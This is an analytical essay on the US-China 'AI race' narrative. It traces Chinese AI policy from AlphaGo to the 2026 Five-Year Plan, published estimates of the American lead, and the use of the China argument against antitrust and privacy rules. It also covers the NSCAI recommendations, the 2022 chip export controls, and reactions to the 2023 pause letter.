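In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Se-dol at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion. Two professors who advise the Chinese government told the New York Times that the matches had galvanised politicians into investing in AI, according to an article on the CNAS website (2017). Axios' *China declares AI war with US* (2017) and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat to US Tech Leadership* called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened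 the United States into the space race. Several months after Lee's defeat, a publication from the Chinese military's joint command centre argued that the result showed AI's "enormous potential" in commanding forces, according to CNAS.

Two advisers' recollections are weak evidence of what motivated the State Council, but the dates are consistent with their account. In May 2016, two months after Lee lost, the Chinese government issued a three-year AI plan, which CSET has translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*.

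President Obama's administration published three reports on AI in 2016, including a national research plan, according to the introductory note to Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report on Chinese military AI. In *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, Metz (2018) wrote that China's plan of July 2017 was "remarkably similar" to these reports. Kania, who had helped translate the Chinese plan, told Metz that the American plans were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy.

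China already had an AI policy in May 2016, so its officials did not need the Americans to give them the idea. But the American reports may well have persuaded them to make AI a national priority, with targets up to 2030. CNAS found that Chinese government bodies routinely translate and study American reports on AI. If Kania is right, an American effort to promote AI research caused the country's main rival to speed up, which is one reason moving faster may not change who arrives first.

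### Putin's remark to schoolchildren

The best-known sentence about an AI race comes from Vladimir Putin. On September 1, 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, he held an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region for an expected online audience of more than a million children. They watched videos about nuclear icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). Putin told them that AI brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he said, as translated in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017).

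Putin also called a monopoly on AI "strongly undesirable" and offered to share Russia's know-how (Associated Press, *Putin*, 2017). In context, his remark about ruling the world was a warning against a single winner, although he had an obvious interest in giving that warning because Russia was behind. The introductory note to Kania's report, published in November 2017, quotes only the remark about ruling the world, directly after mentioning China's plan.

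Putin's remark shows that Americans were not alone in believing that whoever led in AI could dominate everyone else, but it is not evidence of what China intended.

### Chinese policy from 2018 to 2026

On October 31, 2018, Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the group of senior officials who run the Communist Party. He said that China must be in "the front ranks" of AI theory and must have the core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", CNAS reports. According to CCAS's *China-Internal*, an Indian summary of the meeting, he described AI as a starting point for "winning the initiative in international technological competition". *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018), the English account in the state newspaper China Daily, began with economic growth. Xi's speech presented AI as a matter of both international competition and industrial policy.

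Chinese officials had also begun to worry publicly about an arms race. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, called for countries to cooperate to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI". That September, a government think tank urged Beijing to avoid AI arms races. At the same time, the army was building up two new research centres for AI and unmanned systems, with a combined staff of more than 200. China also backed a ban on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered almost nothing. The CNAS report, whose author visited China four times in the second half of 2018, argued that this did not prove the worries insincere, since countries have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

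The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025. Xi said China needed to master advanced chips and basic software, among other things, to "win superiority in the field of AI", according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He also asked for an emphasis on applications, according to a translation by the think tank CSIS.

Later that year the government announced its AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. The initiative is meant to spread AI through Chinese industries, as an earlier "Internet+" policy had done for the internet, with economic growth and the ageing population as the most urgent concerns. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

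In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the Chinese government said it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in Transformer's translation. Transformer takes the wording as a sign that the government has not committed to any particular approach. The Chinese term is also looser than the English one and could mean a system that is useful for many purposes, not necessarily one that equals a human.

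One cautious verb is weak evidence, but officials used much stronger language elsewhere in the same plan, where they called for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on chips. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, quoted that phrase in testimony to a House committee. Chinese planners were evidently willing to use urgent language, but they did not use it for general AI. Their interest may be growing, though, since the AI+ Initiative did not mention general AI and the Five-Year Plan did a few months later.

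### Spending and chips

Nobody outside the Chinese government can compare the two countries' total spending on AI with confidence. CNAS noted in 2019 that China does not disclose what its national and local governments spend, though the total was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". At least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion).

Company figures are easier to find. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, plans to spend over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan testified in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion that year. Transformer reports that, among companies that mainly develop models, the Chinese lab Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

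Beijing has also created a $138 billion national venture capital fund, with robots and other physical uses of AI as a key target. The whole fund equals about a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026, and it won't all go to AI in one year. But this comparison understates the state's contribution, because the state also uses other funding channels and local governments add their own money. The same sum also hires more AI researchers with Chinese doctorates, who CNAS found earned much less than those trained in the West.

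The gap in spending is very weak evidence about how much China wants AGI. Since 2022, export controls have kept Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, and Chan says Chinese start-ups also have far less access to capital. China would therefore spend less than the United States whether it badly wanted AGI or did not care about it.

How China uses its chips is better evidence of its intentions. A government short of chips and determined to build AGI would have a strong reason to pool them, but Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise computing power. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, since officials might think competition between companies is a better way to make progress.

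China does have something like a Manhattan Project, according to Chan, but it is a national effort to build a semiconductor industry that can do without foreign suppliers. Chinese chips had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas before 2023 the American company Nvidia had at least 90%. The effort goes back decades, but Chan says that two rounds of American restrictions, under Trump's first administration and then under Biden, greatly sped it up. Because much of the effort was a reaction to those restrictions, it is weaker evidence that China was racing all along.

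### Published estimates of the American lead

American speakers have variously described China as far behind in AI, about to catch up, and already ahead. Early published estimates described China's position but did not measure it. In August 2017, the Center for Data Innovation's *How Governments Are Preparing for Artificial Intelligence* placed the United States ahead. In February 2018, two analysts of Chinese technology complained in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* of numerous unfounded reports that China had overtaken the United States.

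A more flattering study by Tsinghua University in Beijing, which CNAS summarises, ranked China first in AI papers, patents and venture capital, and second in companies and talent. But more than half of the papers had foreign co-authors, and the study found China weak in hardware and algorithms. An official Chinese white paper of January 2018 also conceded that China lagged behind developed countries overall.

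| Date | Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | "Still a gap" behind developed countries | Chinese government's judgement of theory, algorithms, chips and talent | State Council, translated by DigiChina |
| August 2017 | US appears to be "the early leader" | Development and adoption of AI | Center for Data Innovation |
| February 2018 | Reports that China had overtaken the US "unfounded" | Two analysts' judgement | New America |
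| Mid-2018 | Race of "two giants" | Counts of papers, patents, investment, companies and talent | Tsinghua University, in CNAS |
| January 2025 | US ahead by 3 to 6 months | One DeepSeek model against an earlier OpenAI model | David Sacks, on Fox News |
| 2025 | US ahead by 2%, down from 9% thirteen months before | Performance of American and Chinese systems | Abiri |
| April 2026 | China behind by "several months or more" | Range of industry benchmarks | Chan |
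| May 2026 | "A very substantial lead" for the US | No measure given | President Trump |

These figures can't be joined into one trend, because the estimates of 2017 and 2018 concern whole national industries, while those of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the best models. A 2% difference in performance can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. Sacks's estimate of three to six months and Chan's of "several months or more" are close enough that the lead could have stayed the same or widened somewhat in the fifteen months between them. Chan testified three months before the release of Kimi K3, whose strong results may have narrowed the lead again.

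The table does rule out the most extreme claims about China's progress. Anyone who claimed in 2018 that China had overtaken the United States was contradicting the Chinese government. Dismissing Chinese models in 2026 requires an answer to Chan's finding that their makers "trail closely behind" the American labs despite the export controls.

Chinese labs are a few months behind, but it is less clear that they could take the lead. They stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large distillation campaigns. A lab that relied entirely on distillation could follow the leader at a steady distance for years, and would speed up whenever the leader did. Chan warns against attributing all of the Chinese labs' progress to distillation, since it can improve a model only so far and these labs have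 published real innovations, particularly in getting more out of fewer chips.

Who leads also depends on the measure, and by Chan's account Chinese companies are ahead on some others. Developers download Chinese open-weight models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity. But American companies earn far more money from their models.

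### Is China racing to AGI?

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries, not AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* calls the usual American story of a race with China to AGI "powerful, yet misleading". Rendall and colleagues quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted the story almost entirely by themselves. They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

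The public documents support these writers' view. From the 2017 plan to the 2026 Five-Year Plan, China's government has called for AI in factories, hospitals and the army, and has set no date for AGI. The documents don't support what Altman reportedly told officials in 2017.

But companies' goals matter as well as government documents, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. The United States has no official AGI programme of the kind Altman described either, but OpenAI is still trying to build it. It would be inconsistent to consider companies' goals for the United States but only government plans for China. If AGI comes from steadily improving commercial models, a Chinese company could build it even if the state had never made it a goal, and the state could then take control of it.

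The best reply is that any company can state an ambition, and the Chinese companies have much less money and computing power to pursue theirs. According to Transformer, their leaders and scientists also disagree about what AGI is and how to get there. Chan concludes that if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI, the United States "would hold the decisive advantage". However, that is an argument about who would win, and a company can race even when it is behind, as OpenAI did in 2015.

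China's investment in robots is usually cited as evidence of its interest in practical uses, but it could also be an attempt to reach AGI. Some prominent Chinese scientists believe that a machine has to act in the physical world to become generally intelligent. They include Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's highest prize. A government that took their advice would fund robots in order to reach AGI, so the spending alone is not enough to tell the two motives apart.

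Outsiders can't see much of the debate that would show whether China is racing to build superintelligence. The fullest public account of each of the two Politburo sessions on AI is a report by the state news agency Xinhua, as DigiChina's *Forum* notes. Such reports record what Xi wanted the public and lower officials to hear, which is good evidence of what the government is asking ministries and companies to do. They wouldn't reveal a secret programme, or an argument among leaders about whether to start one. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not seem to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public".

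Intentions can also change, and American statements may help to change them. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which began by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but evidence of China's internal debate is rare, and it suggests that some people there were trying to slow AI development.

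## The China argument in Congress and the press, 2018–2022

American journalists were writing about AI as a race before China published its AI plan in July 2017. In the largest study of the news coverage, the share of AI articles using race language was highest in 2015. Transformer, however, dates American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017, when the plan caught the attention of technology and defence circles.

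### Race language in the news, 2012–2020

*Contending Frames*, a 2021 CSET study by Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 news sources from 2012 to 2020. It found 125,567 that mentioned AI and counted how often these used four "frames", or ways of presenting the subject. The competition frame treats AI as a race between two or more actors. The other frames concern weapons that pick their own targets ("killer robots"), machines that take people's jobs ("world without work") and new wealth ("economic gold rush").

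| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Only 3,207 of the articles, or 2.6%, used any of the four frames. Many of the rest were plain financial reporting.

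The share of AI articles that used the competition frame peaked in 2015, declined and then levelled off. *Mainframes* (2020), an earlier CSET study of some 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, had found the same peak. So China's plan cannot have started the talk of a race, and it did not make the average AI article more likely to mention one than in 2015. News readers still came across the AI race far more often in 2020 than in 2015, mainly because there was far more coverage of AI. The frame's 728 uses in 2020 came to 1.3% of that year's AI articles, which implies about 56,000 articles, nearly half the total for all nine years.

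The frame also includes rivalry between companies, so its use in 2015 doesn't mean that Americans already feared China. The researchers looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry", so an article about two software companies counted as much as one about two armies. These articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation. Three press release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30%. OpenAI's founders were also worried about Google in 2015, not China.

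It could still be true that people were already talking about a race and that China became the rival in it after the plan. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 Wired article, which described talk of an AI arms race as pervasive in the American media by that summer. Imbrie and colleagues can't confirm or refute this narrower claim because they did not count countries and companies separately. Their database also lacked the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, and they advise caution in generalising from it.

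*Mainframes* also recorded why people used race language. Most used it to explain the state of the world. In the United States, those who most often used it to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

### Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate on April 10, 2018, after Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had worked for Trump's campaign, obtained data on 87 million Facebook users. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help, Zuckerberg suggested, according to the Senate record, that companies should explain simply what they do with data, that users should control what they share, and that the law should leave room for innovation. He agreed that companies should get special consent for facial recognition, but said American companies still had to be able to innovate, "or else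 we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

Zuckerberg endorsed a consent rule in the same sentence as his warning, though critics have remembered the warning as an attack on such rules. The warning is hard to assess because he did not say which rule would go too far, and a company could raise it against almost any rule.

Senator Dan Sullivan tried to get Zuckerberg to agree that nobody could have built Facebook in China. Zuckerberg replied that there were "some very strong Chinese internet companies". When Sullivan asked whether Facebook was too powerful, Zuckerberg called those companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" (Office of Senator Dan Sullivan, *Senator Sullivan*, 2018). A photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes, which included a reply to any proposal to split up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

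China was ahead in the facial recognition business. Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* counted three Chinese companies worth at least a billion dollars that specialized in facial recognition, and no American ones. But Quartz attributed this largely to the backing of the Chinese government, which used the technology to watch the public. Looser consent rules for Facebook would not have given American companies a similar government customer. It's also unclear why the United States should want to catch up. If an American lead is preferable because China uses facial recognition for surveillance, that reason disappears once the United States uses it the same way.

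### Antitrust and privacy law

In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, answered calls to split up the company by saying that Chinese technology companies were also powerful and nobody was going to split them up. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), which criticizes how companies used the China argument, quotes the remark. Also in 2019, David S. Lee of the University of Hong Kong argued that size might matter because AI needs data and only very large companies can collect enough of it, according to Biometric Update.

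In July 2020 the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google appeared before the House antitrust subcommittee, and all four pointed to China, according to World Politics Review's *To Counter China Online, Regulate Big Tech*. Zuckerberg (2020) wrote in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* that China was building and exporting an internet "focused on very different ideas". He added in his opening remarks that the vast majority of the top technology companies had been American a decade earlier, but almost half were now Chinese (Rev, 2020).

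Zuckerberg offered no evidence that separating Instagram from Facebook would help Chinese companies. Their growth, which a legislator might reasonably consider, does not show that it would. Inside China, Facebook had been losing nothing to Chinese competitors, because the government blocked it.

The next year the House considered several bills to limit the power of the largest platforms. In September 2021 the CCIA, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, argued that the bills would endanger national security. It wrote that they would limit mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals, and that requiring companies to share data with other services might expose that data to foreign organisations. Twelve former senior security officials signed a similar letter. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations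 funded by or linked to big technology companies. Those ties don't refute the letter, but they mean the signatories' judgments can't be treated as independent of one another.

By then the Chinese government had begun tougher antitrust action against its own giants, including Alibaba and Tencent. Sandberg may still have been right that it would not break them up, but the contrast between American companies under government pressure and Chinese companies favored by their government was much weaker than in 2019. In a July 2021 order, President Biden had also declared that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization" but more competition.

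Opponents of privacy law also cited competition with China. In September 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a proposed federal privacy act could make American companies less competitive during "a global race with China to lead the world in AI". The AI Now Institute objects that China itself had passed a growing body of data protection law. These laws contradict the idea that Chinese companies could do whatever they liked with personal data, though officials may not enforce them well.

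Foreign rivals were also a reason to call for a privacy law. In March 2021 Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist serving on a federal AI commission, told Congress that adversaries were harvesting data on Americans to manipulate or coerce them, and he called for national data protection legislation. His testimony is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

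### The Pentagon and its contractors

Military officials and their suppliers used the China argument to ask for money and cooperation. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned of China's ambitions and called on technology companies to work with the armed forces on AI. Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, has said that "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Transformer reports these appeals and a rise in the Pentagon's AI budget request from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Scale won a $249 million defense contract in 2022.

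An argument about a rival's progress applies better to weapons than to social networks, because an army needs to outperform its opponent. China's military was in fact building up its AI research. However, Wang's figure is hard to check because China does not disclose its total spending on AI. The growth in the budget is also weak evidence that the appeals worked, since AI was improving quickly in those years and the Pentagon would probably have bought more of it anyway.

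### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through its defence policy law for 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other thirteen commissioners included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). The commission's interim report of November 2019 mentioned China more than 50 times, by Fortune's count (2019). In February 2021 Schmidt told senators that the United States "is not playing to win", as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Eric Schmidt Warns Congress* (2021).

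The NSCAI commissioners approved their final report of about 750 pages on March 1, 2021. They wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if current trends did not change. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work described China as "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The commissioners were more careful in the chapter on competition, summarised in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*. They acknowledged that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, though the gap was closing quickly, and wrote that China had "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States.

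This estimate became more definite in Congress. At the House hearing on March 12, Elise Stefanik, the senior Republican on one of the two subcommittees, said the commission had concluded that China "will achieve superiority" within a decade unless the United States fixed its problems by 2025. The commission had written only that there was a chance of this. Stephen Lynch, the Democrat who chaired the other subcommittee, quoted the commission accurately, but added that China and Russia "do not struggle with the moral restrictions" that democracies face over autonomous weapons.

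The commission made over 100 recommendations. The table lists some of the main ones, with reasons the commissioners gave that would hold even if China were far behind.

| Request | Size or terms | Reason that does not depend on China's progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI research outside defence | $32 billion a year by 2026 | Only a few big companies can afford the largest projects |
| Pentagon AI research | $8 billion a year by 2025 | Criminals and terrorists will use AI too |
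| Chip factories | About $35 billion | One plant in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips |
| Digital Service Academy | Free degrees, then five years of government work | Agencies lack technical staff |
| Visas | For people with doctorates in science and technology, after screening | Immigrants start companies and create jobs |
| Lead over China in chips | Two generations, with no end date | None |

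Schmidt requested $40 billion a year. This total combines the figure for research outside defence, which Defense One (2021) reported, with the Pentagon's figure, which Work gave at the hearing. Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending to follow.

Most of these requests would therefore have made sense even if China had been years behind. China's progress made them more urgent and probably more persuasive. OpenAI likewise needed its chips in 2017 whatever Google or Beijing did. People who have independent reasons to support a policy aren't being dishonest when they also mention a rival, but their support is little evidence of how close the rival is.

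Several commissioners worked for companies that sell computing services to the government, so their employers stood to benefit from more federal AI spending. Yet the commission called the concentration of AI in a few companies a threat to American competitiveness, whereas Facebook had presented its size as a defence against China. AI Now Institute credits the commission for this analysis but doubts the remedy, a shared national research facility, because it would probably have to rent its computers from the same few companies.

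### The sceptics and the commission's reply

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, even if nobody had been racing to begin with. They proposed describing AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation. That November, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding warned in Foreign Affairs against zero-sum thinking about America and China, in which every gain for one country is a loss for the other. In 2019 The Intercept mocked the constant warning that China would "beat us there" and asked what "there" was, which none of the speakers described so far had clearly explained.

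Other critics thought Americans were exaggerating China's abilities. He and Heeks cite a comparison showing that American technology companies were worth more than six times as much as Chinese ones in 2020, and a later count of 61 notable AI models from the United States and 15 from China. They also recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet advantages that turned out not to exist.

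These figures are evidence against the claim that China had already caught up. They are weaker evidence against the commission's view, because it had acknowledged that the United States was ahead and was making a forecast for the decade to 2031. Chinese labs have so far stayed close behind American ones without overtaking them, so the commission was right to take China seriously, but its forecast could still prove right or wrong.

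The commissioners also agreed with the sceptics more than their language about winning suggests. They wrote that American and Chinese researchers and markets were deeply connected, often to both countries' benefit, and that cutting those ties could hurt Americans. They recommended "targeted disentanglement" in a few sensitive sectors and a regular high-level dialogue with China on science and technology. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed holding separate talks on AI-enabled weapons so that other disputes would not disrupt them. The commissioners wrote that Chinese progress worried them only because China had an authoritarian government that threatened American interests.

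Schmidt and Work argued that the government should act before it knew more, because by the time everyone could see that China had overtaken the United States, it might be too late to respond. They quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least. Like Musk's rule that it is better to overestimate a competitor, this argument works only for measures that do little harm if the fear proves wrong, such as a second source of chips. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh object that declaring a race is not such a measure, because the rival hears the declaration too. The commission hoped that dialogue would contain that risk, but it also told Americans that they "must win".

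### The export controls of October 2022

The commission also wanted to slow China down. It recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which make most of the equipment for producing advanced chips, adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" towards Chinese buyers, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. Schmidt told the House that the aim was to stay two generations ahead of China. The commissioners saw export controls as an addition to research spending, and NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) says controls "will not supplant investment and innovation".

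In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing Wired, traces the restrictions partly to Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission before joining the White House. The restrictions grew, and Harrell (2024) described them in testimony as part of an "increasingly comprehensive campaign" over the previous five years.

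Officials based this policy on the same premises that others had used to argue for speed, namely that China was close and would do worse things with AI. But a government can widen its lead either by moving faster or by holding the rival back. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 and considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster faces an 80% chance of disaster. If controls reduce the rival's capability by another 0.2, the lead doubles, the leader can be more careful, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Research money that raised the leader's own capability by 0.2 would have the same effect. Dropping safety rules would not, because it reduces caution without widening the lead.

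So people who worry about both China and accidents have a reason to prefer export controls to deregulation. Controls also don't produce any new AI for the rival to copy, an advantage the model leaves out. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on the role of China in American AI policy, argues that the American lead and the risks of AI are both large enough to justify guardrails, even if these stifle some innovation.

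The disadvantage of controls is that they give the rival a reason to make its own chips. Chan says they had that effect in China, although CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China wanted to stop depending on foreign chipmaking equipment long before the United States expanded its controls. If both are right, the controls gave the United States more time but reduced its future influence over China's supply of chips. Whether that was worthwhile depends partly on how American labs use the time.

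### Did the arguments follow the evidence?

Zuckerberg's view of China seems to have changed more than his advice to Congress. Before 2018 he had courted the Chinese government, meeting Xi Jinping, giving lectures in Mandarin and jogging through Beijing's smog. Facebook had reportedly been developing censorship software in the hope of entering the Chinese market. By the 2018 hearing, he was describing Chinese companies as a strategic threat. Those companies had grown, but Quartz suggested that he might have been trying to stave off regulation. At both hearings he said he accepted some regulation of the internet but used China to argue for restraint in regulating.

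American technology lobbyists also kept opposing antitrust law at home after China began to discipline its own technology giants, even though this weakened part of their case. The comparison is imperfect because Sandberg and the CCIA were different speakers making somewhat different points.

None of these speakers named a condition under which they would stop pushing for faster AI development. Schmidt's two-generation target came closest because it is at least measurable. But it is a lead to maintain indefinitely, so a country that reached it would have to keep advancing to hold it.

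The recommended action changed from funding and lighter regulation to holding China back, partly because the commission understood the technology better. It had noticed that the cost of computing was rising steeply at the frontier and that a handful of companies made the machines needed to produce all advanced chips. Zuckerberg, the lobbyists and the contractors had asked for things that would benefit their own companies, whereas the export controls cost American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research sales in China. The controls are therefore better evidence that the officials who imposed them believed what they were saying.

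## Bad actors and the race to AGI, 2023–2024

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were among the first thousand or so signers. The total later passed 31,000 but did not include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

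The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) described the labs as locked in an "out-of-control race". It called for a pause that would be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the labs could not agree quickly. The labs would use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. The pause would apply only to training the largest new models, so companies could keep selling and improving their existing ones.

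The organisers also quoted OpenAI, which had written a month earlier that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced AI projects to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The organisers replied that this point had come.

### Who would gain from a pause

The next day, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) listed five kinds of objection. Only one of them, that a pause would hand an advantage to China, concerned foreign rivals. Other critics thought the organisers exaggerated what AI could do or ignored the harm it was already doing. The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that only governments could enforce a pause.

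Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, made that objection on March 29, the day the letter made the news. He opposed a pause unless China was "prepared to show evidence" that it would do the same, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*. Otherwise, he said, the United States could suffer a "six months to a year disadvantage". Rounds named the rival, estimated how far the United States could fall behind and said what would change his mind, which few people who make race arguments do. His condition was close to that of the organisers, who had asked for a verifiable pause by all key actors.

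It's less clear that any Chinese lab was a key actor. In *On the FLI Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi thought at most four organisations could train a model beyond GPT-4 within the next six months. He also listed other people's objections, including the economist Tyler Cowen's warning about losing to China.

Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission on AI, said in an interview on April 6 that a pause would "simply benefit China". *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he also said the dangers might be worse than people were saying and that companies could end up in a "race to the bottom". He wanted the industry to agree on guardrails while it kept working.

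Others did not name anyone. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman tweeted that a pause would give "the bad guys six more months to catch up" (Business Insider's *Bill Ackman warns pausing AI development will help the 'bad guys'* (2023)). At a Senate hearing that spring, Rounds warned of "our competitors" and did not repeat his earlier condition in the remarks quoted in TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S*. Shyam Sankar of Palantir told the same hearing that China might set the world's AI standards, Gizmodo reported. In June, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, spoke only of "adversaries", according to Newsio's *Tech leaders are calling for an A.I. pause* (2023), although he had named China and Russia on another occasion.

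| Speaker | Date | Rival | Named? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Rounds, senator | March 29, 2023 | China | Yes | Fox News |
| Daniel Petre, technology investor | By March 30, 2023 | China and Russia | Yes | Meyer |
| Center for Data Innovation, think tank | By March 30, 2023 | China | Yes | Meyer |
| Tyler Cowen, economist | About the end of March 2023 | China | Yes | Zvi |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | April 6, 2023 | China | Yes | Prakash |
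| Shyam Sankar, Palantir | Spring 2023 | China | Yes | Gizmodo |
| Jay Obernolte, congressman | March 29, 2023 | "Unscrupulous actors" and "adversaries" | No | Fox News |
| Bill Ackman, investor | By March 31, 2023 | "Bad guys" and "our enemies" | No | Business Insider |
| Mike Rounds, at a hearing | Spring 2023 | "Our competitors" | No | TechTarget |
| Josh Lospinoso, head of the security firm Shift5 | Spring 2023 | "Our adversaries" | No | TechTarget |
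| Alex Karp, head of Palantir | June 2023 | "Our adversaries" | No | Newsio |

Journalists and a blogger chose which replies to report, so the proportions don't mean much. But China was already the usual rival, and people who didn't name a rival may often have meant China. Not every politician objected. JD Vance, then a senator and later Trump's vice president, told Fox News he was "inclined to agree" with Musk and Wozniak that caution was needed.

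### Why an unnamed rival is hard to test

Anyone could have checked Schmidt's remark against Chinese companies' products. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had launched a chatbot called Ernie Bot in March 2023. Prakash noted that it disappointed investors so much that the company lost $3 billion in market value. A fall in the share price is a crude measure of a model's quality, but it bears on whether China could overtake the United States in six months.

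Ackman's remark is much harder to check. He wrote that "our enemies" were working hard to develop their own OpenAI, but he did not say who they were, what they could already do or when they might catch up. Evidence that Chinese models were weak would not refute him, because he could have meant Russians or criminals.

A warning about "bad guys" can survive evidence that would force someone to withdraw a warning about China. To use invented numbers, suppose that five possible rivals, including China, each have an independent 10% chance of being within six months of the American labs. The chance that at least one of them is that close is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If new evidence rules out China, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so someone could still repeat the warning about bad guys almost unchanged.

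There can be good reasons to be vague about who the bad actors are, since governments don't always know who is building what, and useful software may reach criminals as well as states. But criminals could not afford to train a model larger than GPT-4, and the proposed pause would not have affected existing models. Anyone who relies on stealing or adapting American models would have had fewer new ones to take during a pause.

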